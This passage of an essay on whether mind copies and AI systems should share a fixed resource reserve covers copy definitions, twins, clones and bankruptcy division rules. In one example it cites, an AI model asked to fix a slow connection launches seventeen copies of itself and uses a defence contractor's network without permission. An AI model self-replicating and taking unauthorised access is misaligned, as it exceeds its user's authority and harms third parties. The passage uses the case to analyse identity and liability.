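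Even a reliable test of moral status would be too broad to define copying. Suppose Ana employs an AI system that has experiences, but a company trained it from scratch and it has none of her memories. She may owe it decent treatment and perhaps wages, but she hasn't copied herself. A rule about copiers has to require both that the system has a mind and that this mind came from the person's own.

### A claim of its own

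A drafter can't separate copies from assistants just by asking whether a system could hold a share, because the answer depends on the law being drafted. The question is relevant, since only claimants can dilute a fixed pool. But if the law reserves the shares for biological humans, no digital mind can hold one, and every emulation would count as an assistant.

Legal capacity is also a poor guide to whether there is anybody to protect. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and the argument for it does not depend on whether the AI systems are conscious. A legislature could let an A-corp hold a reserved share, even though a company cannot suffer from a lack of resources. It could also deny legal capacity to an emulation that is conscious.

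Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, show in a small simulation how far the number of participants depends on the rules. Sixteen providers plan routes for eight customers, who post 64 prepaid tasks. The simulation makes one exact copy of each provider's planning program and runs the same scenario under three economic institutions:

- **New suppliers.** Each copy becomes an independent supplier that owns its skill, does the work and takes the payment. The run ends with 40 participants: 16 providers, 16 copies and 8 customers.
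- **Licensed capacity.** The original provider owns the copied skill and licenses it. A temporary program carries out each task and disappears without ever having an account. The run ends with 24 participants, after 64 temporary programs have come and gone.
- **Successors.** Each copy inherits its provider's standing commitment but not its money or later history. Provider and copy share a duty for each task that falls to them, and whichever does the work collects the payment. The run ends with 40 participants.

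The planners find the same routes and finish the same tasks at the same times in all three runs. If every participant received a share of the reserve, the copying would add either sixteen claimants or none, and an inspector who looked only at the computations could not tell which.

But Gurney and Morstatter copy a planning skill that keeps no memories, not a mind. Nobody is wronged when a route planner disappears at the end of a task. An emulation of Ana would remember having been her, even if the law classed it as her licensed capacity. The simulation also cannot show the drawbacks of any of the institutions. Every task succeeded and every provider began with an empty account, so the rules about shared duties and inherited money could not have hurt anyone. Gurney and Morstatter themselves say that the simulation has no bearing on incentives or efficiency.

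### Acting and earning for someone else

A test of service would class a system as Ana's assistant if it works only for her and gives her whatever it earns. The test suits ordinary software such as Buzek's double, which brings in subscriptions for Buzek and has no use for the money itself. It also suits the agents that Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would assign to every citizen. Each agent would process every legislative proposal and vote according to its owner's views, and the owner could take over on any matter. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer and denies that it means creating "digital political clones".

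Lavi also discusses digital twins of citizens, each of which Gudiño and colleagues built from a short list of demographic characteristics and preferences between pairs of options. Such a twin might predict a person's vote, but it contains far too little of the person to be a copy.

The lawyer comparison also shows the test's weakness. A lawyer acts for her client but is still a person with her own life and income. If Ana keeps an emulation as an unpaid servant, it does all its work for her and she takes all its earnings, so the test counts it as an assistant because she exploits it. If she started paying it, she could lose her own reserved share.

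A strict reading of the test would also exclude much of today's software. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI agent's goals emerge from its training, its provider's standing instructions, the user's request and its working environment, rather than simply reproducing the user's goals. An assistant may therefore do things its user never wanted, but that does not make it a copy of anybody.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each AI action to a human, who may be held responsible for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals of their own, so that the agent that misbehaved can be penalised. In their example, a user asks the AI model Claude to improve a slow internet connection, and it launches seventeen copies of itself. When the network turns out to have used a defence contractor's connection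 without permission, it is unclear whether the Claudes were eighteen agents or one.

For a swarm like this, the reserve needs only thin identity. All eighteen programs work for a user who has one share before and after the task. Copies of a person also raise the thick question, because a split rule depends on how many members a copy family has. Counting by goals does not always give the right number. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins who are both happy as long as either gets what she wants. The law would have to punish both to deter either, so for that purpose they are a single agent, but they are still two people who each need to eat. Two of Ana's copies could be just as devoted to each other, yet each would still need its own computing time and could suffer while the other did not.

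### Seven cases

The table applies the tests to seven cases. The entries on moral status are the least certain, and those for emulations follow Bostrom and Shulman in assuming that a faithful emulation would be conscious.

| Case | From a brain scan? | Resembles the person? | Moral status? | Could claim a share itself? | Acts and earns only for the person? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
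| Stored scan never run | Yes | No behaviour to compare | Probably not while idle | No | Does nothing | Not yet a copy |
| Chatbot trained on someone's messages | No | Partly, especially to strangers | Doubtful | No | Usually | AI assistant |
| Digital twin that votes or answers surveys for a citizen | No | Modestly | Doubtful | No | Voting: yes. Surveys: it may serve a researcher | AI assistant or research tool |
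| Swarm of AI assistants | No | No | Doubtful | Only through a device such as an A-corp | Mostly | AI assistants, however many there are |
| Full emulation kept as a servant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the law lets it | Yes | Copy |
| Copy ended after one task | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it runs | Only while it runs, if the law lets it | Yes | Copy while it runs |
| Heavily edited copy | Yes | Perhaps not | Depends on the edits | Depends on the edits and the law | Depends on its work | Copy, unless no mind remains |

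A stored scan is a recording until somebody runs it, although the date of the scan may matter for other reasons. The servant is clearly a copy of Ana, since it has her memories and character and only its working conditions make it look like a tool.

A copy that ends after one task is not necessarily just an assistant. Brunet describes a "delegate", a partial clone that has one limited task and a short life and leaves a brief testament when it ends. A delegate with only a fragment of someone's knowledge may be no more than an assistant. But if Ana starts a full emulation of herself in the morning and deletes it in the evening, that emulation remembers her whole life and may not want to stop.

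Short-lived copies are awkward to count. Suppose Ana runs 365 copies in a year, one after another, for a day each. An official would find one copy on any given date, but 365 if he counted every copy she ran that year. Together they use as much computing time as one copy that runs all year. Running time seems the fairest measure for a share of resources meant to cover upkeep, but it would be a poor measure of how many people Ana had created and deleted.

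Gurney and Morstatter leave open how institutions should govern modified descendants. Editing is also the easiest way to defeat a resemblance test. Ana could change her copy's name, delete its memories of her family and give it an interest in bookkeeping. With enough edits, it would no longer resemble her, though it might suffer as much as before. A test based on descent makes more sense. An edited copy would stay in Ana's copy family, and so would any copies made from it, unless the edits had left nothing capable of experience. Ana should have to prove that, because she would benefit.

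These cases support defining a copy first by its origin and presuming that it has moral status. A system would count as a copy if it ran a whole mind derived from a scan of somebody's brain, regardless of its work or what its owner called it. Other systems that act for a person would count as AI assistants unless there was good evidence that they had experiences. A system with experiences would fall under the general law on digital minds. If it also had a particular person's memories and character, the rule on copies should apply even without a scan.

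### The incentive to deny that a copy is a person

If people lose their share for copying themselves but not for using an AI assistant, they gain by describing a person-like copy as a tool. Suppose Ana has nine emulations, each of which earns 0.5 units a year and costs 0.1 to run. If the law treats them as people, they keep their wages and pay their own costs. If it treats them as her tools, she keeps her share of 10 units and collects a surplus of 0.4 from each emulation, or 3.6 in total.

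| Rule | Ana's income if the emulations are people | Ana's income if they are tools | Gain from calling them tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rule | 10 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| Split rule, equal parts | 1 | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| Forfeiture rule | 0 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

Under every rule, Ana has a motive to deny her copies' status, because she can then take their wages. With these numbers, the motive is almost four times as strong under forfeiture as under the keep rule, and nearly as strong under an equal split as under forfeiture.

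Some reactions to a rule that takes resources from people who copy themselves would be harmless. If Ana used ordinary AI assistants instead of making copies, fewer minds would need support. The danger is that she could make the same emulations and call them something else. She might also train them to deny that they feel anything, but such denials are weak evidence that they don't. Schwitzgebel quotes a passage in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote that it was not conscious and was replying only "to defend my honor".

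The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected only a minority of digital minds to falsely and systematically deny their own experiences. But Caviola and Saad did not ask about a world in which owners lose income whenever a copy admits to being conscious. The experts also expected the public to underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare, so people might readily believe false denials. Arbel and colleagues add that people who could be liable for an AI's actions will prefer those actions to be hard to trace to them. A copier who could lose her share has a similar reason to hide where an emulation came from, and any system of checks would have to account for this.

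A law that let every running emulation keep its wages, whatever its owner called it, would remove 3.6 units from each gain in the table. Ana would then gain nothing from the label under the keep rule, but she would still gain 9 units under the split rule and 10 under forfeiture, because the label would still protect her own share. To remove those gains, the law would have to let her keep her full share or classify the system by facts she cannot change by relabelling it, such as its descent from a brain scan.

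The incentive would reverse if the law gave every copy a full share, because Ana could then profit by passing off chatbots as people. Nine chatbots added to the 100-person pool would together draw about 83 units a year, which she could spend as she pleased. A chatbot should not qualify merely because it claims to remember her childhood, and Ana's own account of what it is should not count as evidence either way.

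## Why identical twins and clones are different

Identical twins are an obvious objection to any special rule for copies. They have almost exactly the same genes, yet no welfare system makes them share one income. A biological clone would be in a similar position. If a reserve pays each twin and clone a full share, its drafters must explain why an original with nine emulations is a different case. This comparison goes beyond the existing literature, in which medical researchers discuss how twins arise and ethicists discuss whether to allow cloning.

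### How identical twins arise

Identical twins begin as one fertilised egg. The embryo divides early on, and each part grows into a separate child. Biologists do not fully understand why it divides. Jin, Han and Zenker (2024) describe the classic model in *Cellular mechanisms of monozygotic twinning*: a split during the first three days produces twins with separate outer membranes, and a later split produces twins who share one. But some fertility patients who received a single embryo already past that point have had twins with separate membranes, so later splits may produce them too.

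*New insights into the (epi)genetics of twinning* (Van Dongen, Hubers and Boomsma, 2023) reports three to four pairs of identical twins per 1,000 births. The rate varies little with place, time or the mother's age, and the leading hypothesis is that the embryo splits at random. Fraternal twins, who come from two eggs, are much more common in some countries than in others.

Birth statistics often combine identical and fraternal twins. *A Decade of Decline in Twin Childbearing in the United States, 2014–2024* (Martin and Osterman, 2026) reports 109,195 American babies from twin deliveries in 2024, or 30.1 per 1,000 births, down from 33.9 in 2014. If three to four births per 1,000 produced an identical pair, roughly 11,000 to 14,500 such pairs were born that year, about a fifth to a quarter of all twin pairs.

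Fertility treatment raises the odds of identical twins. Paul, Venetis and colleagues (2025), in *Incidence and risk factors of monozygotic twinning following ART*, studied 154,671 live births in Australia and New Zealand that followed the transfer of a single embryo. They had no DNA tests, so they estimated the number of identical pairs from the twins' sexes. Boy-girl twins must be fraternal, and about half of fraternal twins should be the same sex, so they subtracted the 387 boy-girl pairs from the 2,646 same-sex pairs. That left 2,259 identical pairs, or 1.5% of births, compared with about 0.4% after natural conception.

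Parents who want identical twins can do little to get them unless a clinic deliberately splits the embryo. Takala and Häyry (2025) write in *Pure Cloning* that some jurisdictions allow this. Natural identical twinning adds about four people to every 1,000 births, a rate so steady that a reserve could budget for them decades ahead.

### What a clone would be

To clone an adult, a laboratory would remove the nucleus from an egg, fuse the egg with one of the adult's body cells, and implant the resulting embryo in a womb. The child would have nearly all the adult's genes, but a little of its DNA would come from the egg. A clone could therefore be slightly less genetically similar to the adult than an identical twin would be.

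If Ana were cloned at 40, the clone would in effect be her twin sister, born 40 years after her. The clone would start life as an infant and have to learn to talk. She would grow up among different people and might dislike everything Ana likes.

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Takala and Häyry report that her makers used 277 eggs to get 29 embryos, 13 pregnancies and one lamb. Scientists have since cloned many other species, including, in a 2020 study, macaque monkeys with no sign of abnormal development. There is still no reliable report of a cloned human. In *Human reproductive cloning*, Greely (2020) was surprised that nobody had even announced an attempt, since scientists had been able to clone human embryos for nearly seven years.

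Bans on human cloning are less widespread than many people assume. Takala and Häyry list 14 countries that banned it within a year of the news about Dolly, and say that more than thirty others followed within a few years. An undated count in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* gives about 46 countries with formal bans, less than a quarter of the world's total, and Greely notes that many countries have never banned it. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. In the United States, The New Atlantis' 2015 *Appendix* on state cloning laws found that federal law on cloning only limited research funding, although at least 17 states prohibited cloning to produce children.

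These laws would do little to stop mind copying, because they are about genes. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol, which the Center for Genetics and Society quotes, forbids any intervention that seeks to create a person "genetically identical to another human being, whether living or dead". An emulation has no genes, so Ana could make 900 of them without breaking that rule. The rule doesn't cover natural twins either, because nobody intervened to create them.

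Even if cloning were banned, a cloned child would have a full claim on the reserve because she would be a living biological human. A court could punish the clinic that broke the law, but the child would need food and housing like any other. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, her unusual origin would not lower her moral status.

### Two births and two shares

Suppose Ana and her identical twin, Bea, both belong to the 100-person reserve, and each draws 10 units a year. They count as two people, just as they would if Bea were a fraternal twin or had been born three years later. Some reserves might give newborns no new share and make parents provide for them out of their own shares. The twins would still get whatever two ordinary siblings would get.

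Making Ana and Bea divide one share would leave each with 5 units because the embryo they came from split. Van Dongen and colleagues describe chemical marks on DNA that identical twins carry for life, and which might one day reveal that somebody had a twin who disappeared early in the pregnancy. If the split were reason enough to divide a share, a man born without a twin could lose half his income because a laboratory test showed that he once had one.

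When Ana copies her mind, someone who already holds a share decides to create more people who might claim one. No such person exists when an embryo splits. Even if a clinic divides the embryo at the parents' request, the parents are choosing to have two children, much as they might by having two different embryos implanted. A law that granted shares from conception would blur this distinction, because an embryo would hold a share and then split in two. Granting shares from birth avoids the problem.

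The other difference is memory. Bea may look like Ana, but she doesn't remember signing Ana's lease or receiving Ana's payments, so she has no reason to think Ana's share is hers. A copy of Ana remembers both. If psychological continuity gives a person a claim, as some theories of identity suggest, then the copy has a claim to the share Ana already holds, while Bea has a claim only to her own.

This contrast may weaken with time. After thirty years of separate experience, a copy might resemble Ana no more than Bea does, and it would be odd to keep treating Ana and the copy as one person just because they remember the same childhood. But the copy would still exist because a shareholder chose to make it, and a rule that gave it a full share after enough years would reward anyone who made a copy and waited.

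### The garden-debris reactor

Pregnancy is also too slow for twins to become a problem. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could reproduce almost as easily as software, by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor that produced a baby every few minutes. They use this case to test whether a limit on reproduction would be unfair to digital minds.

If people could use a reactor to make enormous numbers of babies, Shulman and Bostrom think societies would restrict how fast they could have children. Otherwise, a few people who made far more babies than they could support would soon bankrupt any welfare system. The state might require parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or issue a limited number of reproductive permits. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such limits would be acceptable for these humans, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds.

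In the 100-person reserve, one reactor that made a baby every five minutes would add 288 claimants in a day, and each person's payment would fall from 10 units to 2.6. After a week there would be 2,116 claimants with less than half a unit each. All the newcomers would be biological humans, and none would be a copy of anybody. The neighbours would lose their income solely because new claimants had become quick and cheap to make. Bostrom and Shulman give ease of copying as the reason for special rules on digital reproduction, and that reason would apply equally to a biological population with reactors.

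A bond that covered 18 years of childhood at 10 units a year would come to 180 units, but a child who lived to 80 would draw 800. The neighbours would bear the other 620 unless the bond covered a whole lifetime, which few parents could afford. Permits would keep the number of people sharing the pool at 100 if the state issued one for each death. Neither remedy takes away a parent's share or denies one to a child already born.

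However, the reactor explains only part of what is troubling about copies. Suppose that copying a mind took nine months and cost as much as raising a child. If Ana makes one copy and the law admits it to the pool, everybody's payment falls from 10 units to 9.9, just as it would if she had a baby. But there are now two adults who remember owning the same flat and drawing the same income. Slowing reproduction protects her neighbours' payments, but it doesn't settle who inherits Ana's place in the reserve, a question that births don't raise.

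### An adult clone with copied memories

The same question could arise without computers. If a laboratory grew an adult body from Ana's cells and gave its brain her memories and character, the woman who woke up would remember being Ana, as an emulation would. Nobody can yet grow such a body or give a brain someone else's memories and character.

A reserve that paid every biological human would have to pay a biological copy of Ana. Nine such copies would cost Ana's neighbours as much as nine emulations with full shares, and a statute that defined copies as digital minds would not cover them. Excluding digital minds from the reserve therefore solves the copying problem only if every copy is digital.

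Right after the reactor, Shulman and Bostrom discuss a case close to this one and suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share a vote with the duplicates. They do not explain why this remedy differs from the bonds and permits they suggest for babies. One likely reason is that reactor babies could not vote for many years, which would give a legislature time to respond, while duplicates would be adults from the first day and would probably agree with their creator.

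Counting bodies works well for twins but badly for the woman from the laboratory. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley (2023) proposes counting original biological individuals, so that a person and any uploads share one set of rights. He reasons that an upload once had a body, even if it has none now. Ana and Bea were born as two individuals, so they would count as two. The woman has her own body, which suggests a second set of rights, but she remembers living in Ana's body, which suggests that she should share Ana's set.

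Ana's copied memories matter here, not her genes. If the laboratory had put her memories into a body grown from a stranger's cells, two people would still remember holding her share. A person grown from Ana's cells without her memories would be an ordinary clone, with no claim to anything of hers. A definition of copying based on the mind's origin should therefore cover brains as well as computers.

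The remedy might still have to differ, because a body needs far more resources than an emulation. If a human needs 4 units a year to survive, Ana's 10 units can sustain two bodies but not three, whereas nine emulations at 0.1 units each would use only 0.9 units. Requiring funds in advance would therefore matter much more for biological duplicates than for digital ones.

### Could mass cloning inflate claims?

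A critic might reply that ordinary clones could also dilute the shares in a reserve. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state mass-produces people by splitting embryos. If a rich man paid for 1,000 clones of himself and they all joined the 100-person pool, each payment would drop to 0.91 units. A rule that covers people who copy their minds but not him may seem arbitrary.

The danger is real, but it comes from the number of children, not their genes. Each clone needs an egg, a womb and nine months, like any other baby, so cloning doesn't increase the number of children a population can bear. The man could hire the same 1,000 women to carry embryos from 1,000 different couples, and the pool would shrink by the same amount. A rule against genetic duplicates would stop the cloning but allow this second plan. Permits or bonds would cover both, and they would still work if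 artificial wombs made large numbers of births much easier.

A rule about births would also place the burden on the right person, whoever arranged the birth. Someone who copies their own mind is usually responsible for the copy, but a person could be cloned without knowing it if a clinic used cells from a stored tissue sample. If being cloned reduced a person's share, Ana could lose income because a stranger wanted a child with her genes.

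## Splitting one share between a person and their copies

A split rule gives a person and their copies, together, the share that the person had before copying. If Ana makes nine copies, the ten of them share 10 units a year, and her 99 neighbours in the reserve still get 10 units each. The neighbours are as safe as they would be if the copies got nothing, but the copies have something to live on. The idea comes from proposals about votes, and applying it to income raises problems that those proposals do not address.

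### One vote for a copy family

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share a vote with their copies, because otherwise whoever was willing and able to pay for the most copies would win elections. They don't say whether the vote would be split equally, or what would happen if a copy made more copies.

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley's rule of counting original biological individuals covers much more than votes. A person and their uploads also share one unit of moral worth, which is how much someone's interests count when we add up everyone's welfare. Dearnaley says either the copies or the rest of society will need rules for splitting what the group shares or assigning it to one member, but proposes none.

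Splitting one share between a person and their copies works better for votes than for rights. Ana and her nine copies can each cast a tenth of a vote, but a tenth of a right not to be tortured is no protection. It also seems wrong to count a copy's pain at a tenth of its normal weight, since the existence of nine similar minds doesn't make the pain milder. A legislature can refuse to divide rights or discount pain and still divide votes and payments, which, unlike protection from torture, have to be limited.

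Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked for suggestions about democracy among emulations in *Ideas wanted*, an internet forum thread. One participant proposed keeping total voting power constant, so that anyone who made a copy would divide their voting power with it. If copies start with their maker's opinions, copying would not change an election result until somebody changed their mind. Another suggested giving copies a vote after a moderate period, once they had diverged from the original, much as children wait 18 years to vote. A sceptic replied that children already tend to share their parents' politics, and that people who could design their copies would make the resemblance much stronger.

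A more elaborate suggestion was to build a leader from memories contributed by every voter and discard duplicate memories, so that a thousand copies would have hardly more influence than one person. This has no equivalent for income, because two copies with the same memories need twice as much computing time as one.

A participant proposed that an illegal copy should take over its maker's rights and property. Someone asked what would happen to a person who made a hundred copies before the authorities intervened, since a hundredth of a guaranteed minimum income might be too little to survive on. The same objection applies to any rule that divides one income among many people.

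### Where income differs from votes

Limiting each copy family to one share of a fixed pool protects neighbours in the same way as limiting it to one vote. Each of Ana's neighbours keeps one vote in 100, or 10 units in a pool of 1,000. Under either rule, a rich person can't get a larger part of the total by buying more hardware.

But small fractions of a vote are still useful when combined. If Ana and her nine copies agree, their ten tenths have the same effect as the vote she used to cast alone. An income too small to live on does not become sufficient because nine other people have the same amount. If a human needs 2 units a year to live, an equal division leaves Ana with exactly enough after four copies, and a fifth reduces her share to 1.67 units. If a human needs 4 units, as in the earlier example of biological duplicates, her second copy already leaves her with too little. She would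 need help from her copies or income from elsewhere.

A family could decide by majority how to cast a joint vote, but it would be dangerous to let it divide its income that way. If six of Ana's nine copies formed a majority, they could take 1.67 units each and leave Ana and the other three with nothing. Ana has the only human body to feed, and once she has two copies, they can outvote her. The law should therefore give each member a right to a definite portion, rather than pay the family a lump sum and let its members divide it.

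A copy's speed also matters. A participant in Armstrong's thread asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should get ten times the voting power, since a four-year term of government would feel like forty years to it. For income, speed matters because it affects what a copy costs to run. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that, up to speeds well above human ones, doubling a digital mind's speed would require roughly twice the hardware. If a copy costs 0.1 units a year at normal speed, one that runs ten times as fast would cost about 1 unit, the same as ten ordinary copies. Under an equal division, Ana would keep 5 units if she made the fast copy but only 0.91 if she made ten ordinary ones, although both options provide the same amount of thinking. This would give people a reason to make fewer, faster copies, which might be good because fewer minds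 would depend on each share.

### Equal splits and branch splits

A family can grow after the first division, so the law has to specify whose portion shrinks when a member makes another copy. Under an equal split, every member's portion shrinks. If Ana and her nine copies get 1 unit each and one of the copies then makes ten more, each of the 20 members gets 0.5 units. The copy that made the new ones and its ten copies now receive 5.5 units between them, up from 1, while the other nine members each lose half their income.

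An equal split recreates the fixed-pool problem within the family. If a family has *n* members and one of them makes *k* copies, each of the others loses a fraction *k*/(*n* + *k*) of their portion. The same formula gives the loss to Ana's neighbours when copies get full shares, except that *n* is then the size of the reserve. A family is smaller than the reserve, so the same number of copies causes a greater loss. Each member of the 100-person reserve would lose 9.1% of their income if ten new full claimants joined, but each of the first ten members of Ana's family loses 50% when ten more join.

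Each copy also has a reason to make more copies before its siblings do, at least if it cares about the income of the copies it makes as much as its own. Ana can't protect herself by deciding to stop copying, because any of her copies can continue. If the family grew to 100 members, each would receive 0.1 units, which is enough to run a copy but far too little to feed Ana.

A branch split takes the new copy's portion only from whoever made it. When Ana makes her first copy, each has 5 units. If the copy then copies itself, it and the new copy have 2.5 units each, while Ana keeps her 5. The proposal in Armstrong's thread would divide voting power this way. The split also fits the principle that Casal and Williams defend for children, that the people who decide to create someone should provide the resources.

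The two methods resemble two ways of dividing an inheritance. Suppose a woman's two children have died before her, one leaving three children and the other leaving one. If her will divides the estate per capita, Latin for "by heads", each of the four grandchildren gets a quarter. If it divides the estate per stirpes, "by roots", each dead child's branch gets half, so the only child gets a half and the three siblings get a sixth each. An equal split divides the copy family's share per capita. A branch split is closer to per stirpes, because new copies in one branch don't reduce another branch's share. Dearnaley's rule works per stirpes across the whole population, with each original biological person as the root of a branch.

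But inheritance is easier to divide. A will normally takes effect once, when the number of heirs is nearly settled, and grandchildren usually inherit only if their parent has died. A reserve pays Ana and her copies at the same time, every year, and any of them might make another copy before the next payment. The order in which copies are made can therefore change how much each of them gets.

The table shows four ways for Ana's family to reach ten members. It assumes that someone who makes several copies at once divides their portion equally with all of them.

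| How the nine copies come about | Equal split: Ana gets | Branch split: Ana gets | Branch split: her first copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana makes all nine at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana makes nine, one after another | 1 | 0.02 | 5 |
| Ana makes one, which then makes eight at once | 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Ana makes one, which makes the next, and so on | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |

If Ana makes all nine copies herself, one at a time, she halves her share nine times and ends up with 0.02 units, while her first copy still has 5. If she persuades her first copy to make the other eight, she keeps 5. The family has the same number of members with the same needs in both cases, so it is hard to see why Ana's income should differ by a factor of 256. People with good legal advice would choose the order that leaves them the most, but those without it could lose almost their entire share.

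A legislature could reduce this problem by dividing a person's original share equally among that person and all the copies they had ever made. Ana and her nine copies would then get 1 unit each, whether she made them in a day or over a decade. But her first copy, which began with 5 units, would lose 4 of them because of Ana's later decisions. It remembers agreeing to one copy, but nobody asked it about the other eight. The rule would also do nothing about the third and fourth cases in the table, where Ana leaves the copying to her first copy.

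The branch split still seems better than the equal split on one important point, because no copy can reduce its siblings' income by copying itself. Its weakness is that the size of a portion depends on family history, regardless of what the recipient needs.

### The theory of conflicting claims

Economists have studied a similar problem in bankruptcy. When a failed firm owes its creditors more than it has left, a rule must divide what is left according to the size of their claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) traces the formal model to O'Neill's 1982 work. O'Neill also asked which rules would stop creditors from gaining by pooling their claims or by splitting one claim among several claimants, who might be fictitious.

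Three common rules divide the share differently. Proportional division gives everyone the same percentage of their claim. Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. Constrained equal losses leaves everyone short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody loses more than they claimed.

Suppose that 100 units are available and two people claim 100 each. All three rules give them 50 each. Now suppose one of them divides their claim between two people, who claim 50 each. Constrained equal awards gives each of the three claimants 33.3 units, so the two who split the claim get 66.7 together. Constrained equal losses subtracts 33.3 from each claim, which leaves those two with 33.3 together. Proportional division gives them 25 each, or 50 together, the same as before the split.

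Under proportional division, people cannot gain by merging or splitting claims, because the payment depends only on the sum of the claims. If the estate is *E* and all claims add up to *C*, two people with claims *a* and *b* receive *E*(*a* + *b*)/*C* between them, however they divide *a* + *b*. O'Neill proved that proportional division is the only rule that removes all gains from merging and splitting while meeting a few other conditions, such as treating claimants alike apart from the size of their claims. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, showed that several of those conditions are unnecessary. With at least three potential claimants, proportional division is the only rule that pays out the whole estate, removes the gains from merging or splitting between any two claimants, and meets a mild condition on how far payments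 can vary.

Creditors can also exploit constrained equal awards by transferring part of a claim to one another. In an example from Ju and colleagues, a firm with 6 units left owes its three creditors 1, 3 and 3 units, and under the rule they receive 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If one of the creditors owed 3 first transfers a unit of their claim to the creditor owed 1, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone receives 2. Together, the two who made the transfer now get 4 units instead of 3.5, and they can share the gain. Under proportional division, the pair would have received the same total with or without the transfer.

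Constrained equal losses has the opposite weakness of rewarding people for merging their claims. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) examines a broad class of rules that give the same result whether the estate is divided in one step or its size is revised up or down along the way. Only proportional division removes the gain from both splitting and merging.

For a reserve, the choice of rule would matter in a bad year. Suppose that each original has a claim of 10 units, and that Ana and her nine copies have divided hers into ten claims of 1. The 100-person reserve then has only 800 units to pay claims of 1,000. If Ana had made no copies, each of the three rules would pay everyone 8 units. After she has copied herself, the results differ:

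| Rule in a year with 800 units | Ana's family gets | Each neighbour gets |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional division | 8 | 8 |
| Constrained equal awards | 10 | 7.98 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 8.08 |

A legislature might well choose constrained equal awards because that rule protects people with small claims. But Ana's family has ten small claims only because she copied herself, and the rule would spare the family a cut that all her neighbours have to bear. Constrained equal losses would leave the whole family with nothing. Cutting every payment by the same percentage avoids both results, and officials would not need to know how many members each family has.

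The theorem applies only if copying divides an existing claim. If the law gives every copy a new claim of 10 units, the total of the claims grows, and proportional division no longer protects the neighbours. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a copy deserves a claim of its own. Unlike O'Neill's fictitious claimants, who need nothing, a conscious copy needs computing time, and it may have done nothing to deserve being treated as a trick to gain a larger share.

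The theorem does help explain the difference between the two kinds of split. Under an equal split, a copy that makes ten more creates ten new claims on the family's share, so its branch gains at its siblings' expense. Under a branch split, the copy and its ten new copies divide the claim it already had. The branch split therefore applies proportional division to copies of copies, which removes the gain from copying both within a family and between families.

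### Copies that want separate lives

Schwitzgebel doubts that either way of counting would be fair to beings that can divide and merge at will. In his example, a conscious AI system is one individual on Monday and a thousand on Tuesday. On Wednesday the thousand recombine into one, who remembers everything they did. On Thursday it divides into a thousand again, and 200 of them go on to lead separate lives. Schwitzgebel asks how many votes, stimulus cheques and chances of a place at the local college such a being should get.

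If each copy gets a full share, a person can copy themselves to take most of the resources and elect their favourite candidate. If all the copies split one share, those who want to live independently will be poor and have little political influence. Their alternative is to merge back into the others, which might be like a death sentence for someone who had begun a separate life.

The numbers for Ana's share support Schwitzgebel's worry. If she had 999 copies, an equal split would give her and each copy 0.01 units a year, a tenth of what a copy needs to run. If 800 of the thousand merged into one and the other 200 stayed separate, the 201 remaining members would each get about 0.05 units, half of what a copy needs. A branch split might leave some of them comfortable, but the others would get even less.

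Schwitzgebel's example leaves out the copies' wages. On the earlier figures, each of Ana's nine copies earns 0.5 units a year and costs 0.1 to run, so the copies can support themselves. An equal split would still give each copy another unit and leave Ana with 1, half of what she needs to live. If the copies had no work, they would need part of the share, but far less than she does.

Dividing the share in proportion to need would be better. If Ana needs 2 units and each of her nine unemployed copies needs 0.1, together they need 2.9 units and have 10. Ana would get 6.9 units and each copy 0.34, so everyone would have about 3.4 times what they need. But if one copy made ten more, everyone else's portion would still shrink by about a quarter.

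To prevent that, the law could require anyone who makes a copy to pay for its upkeep out of their own portion. Ana would keep 9.1 units after nine copies, regardless of the order she made them in. A copy with only 0.1 units could not make another unless it earned or was given more. The copies could object that they remember owning the whole share and now get barely enough to keep running. Their objection is strongest if they have no work and Ana is living in luxury on the rest, so a legislature might set the minimum somewhat above bare upkeep.

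Any such arrangement can support only a limited number of copies. Ana needs 2 units, and the remaining 8 can support 80 copies at 0.1 units each. With an 81st unemployed copy, the share would be too small to keep Ana alive and all the copies running. Even a law that relies on splitting would therefore need to cap the number of copies or require proof of other funds.

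## Keeping or losing the whole share

A legislature could leave the share undivided and either let the original keep it or make the original forfeit it. Under the keep rule, Ana still draws 10 units a year after making nine copies, and each of her 99 neighbours still gets 10. Under forfeiture, Ana gets nothing, and if her 10 units stay in the pool, each neighbour gets 10.10. Both rules are easier to administer than a split, because officials need no formula and don't have to count the copies. But neither rule gives the copies any income from the reserve.

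### Who supports the copies under a keep rule

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumes something close to a keep rule, though only to simplify an example. A contract lawyer who is already an emulation considers an offer from someone who would pay to copy her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her unique possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might agree if the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it began with, would cover the minimum it needed for a life worth living. If wages were high enough, the copy could even begin in debt for its own computer.

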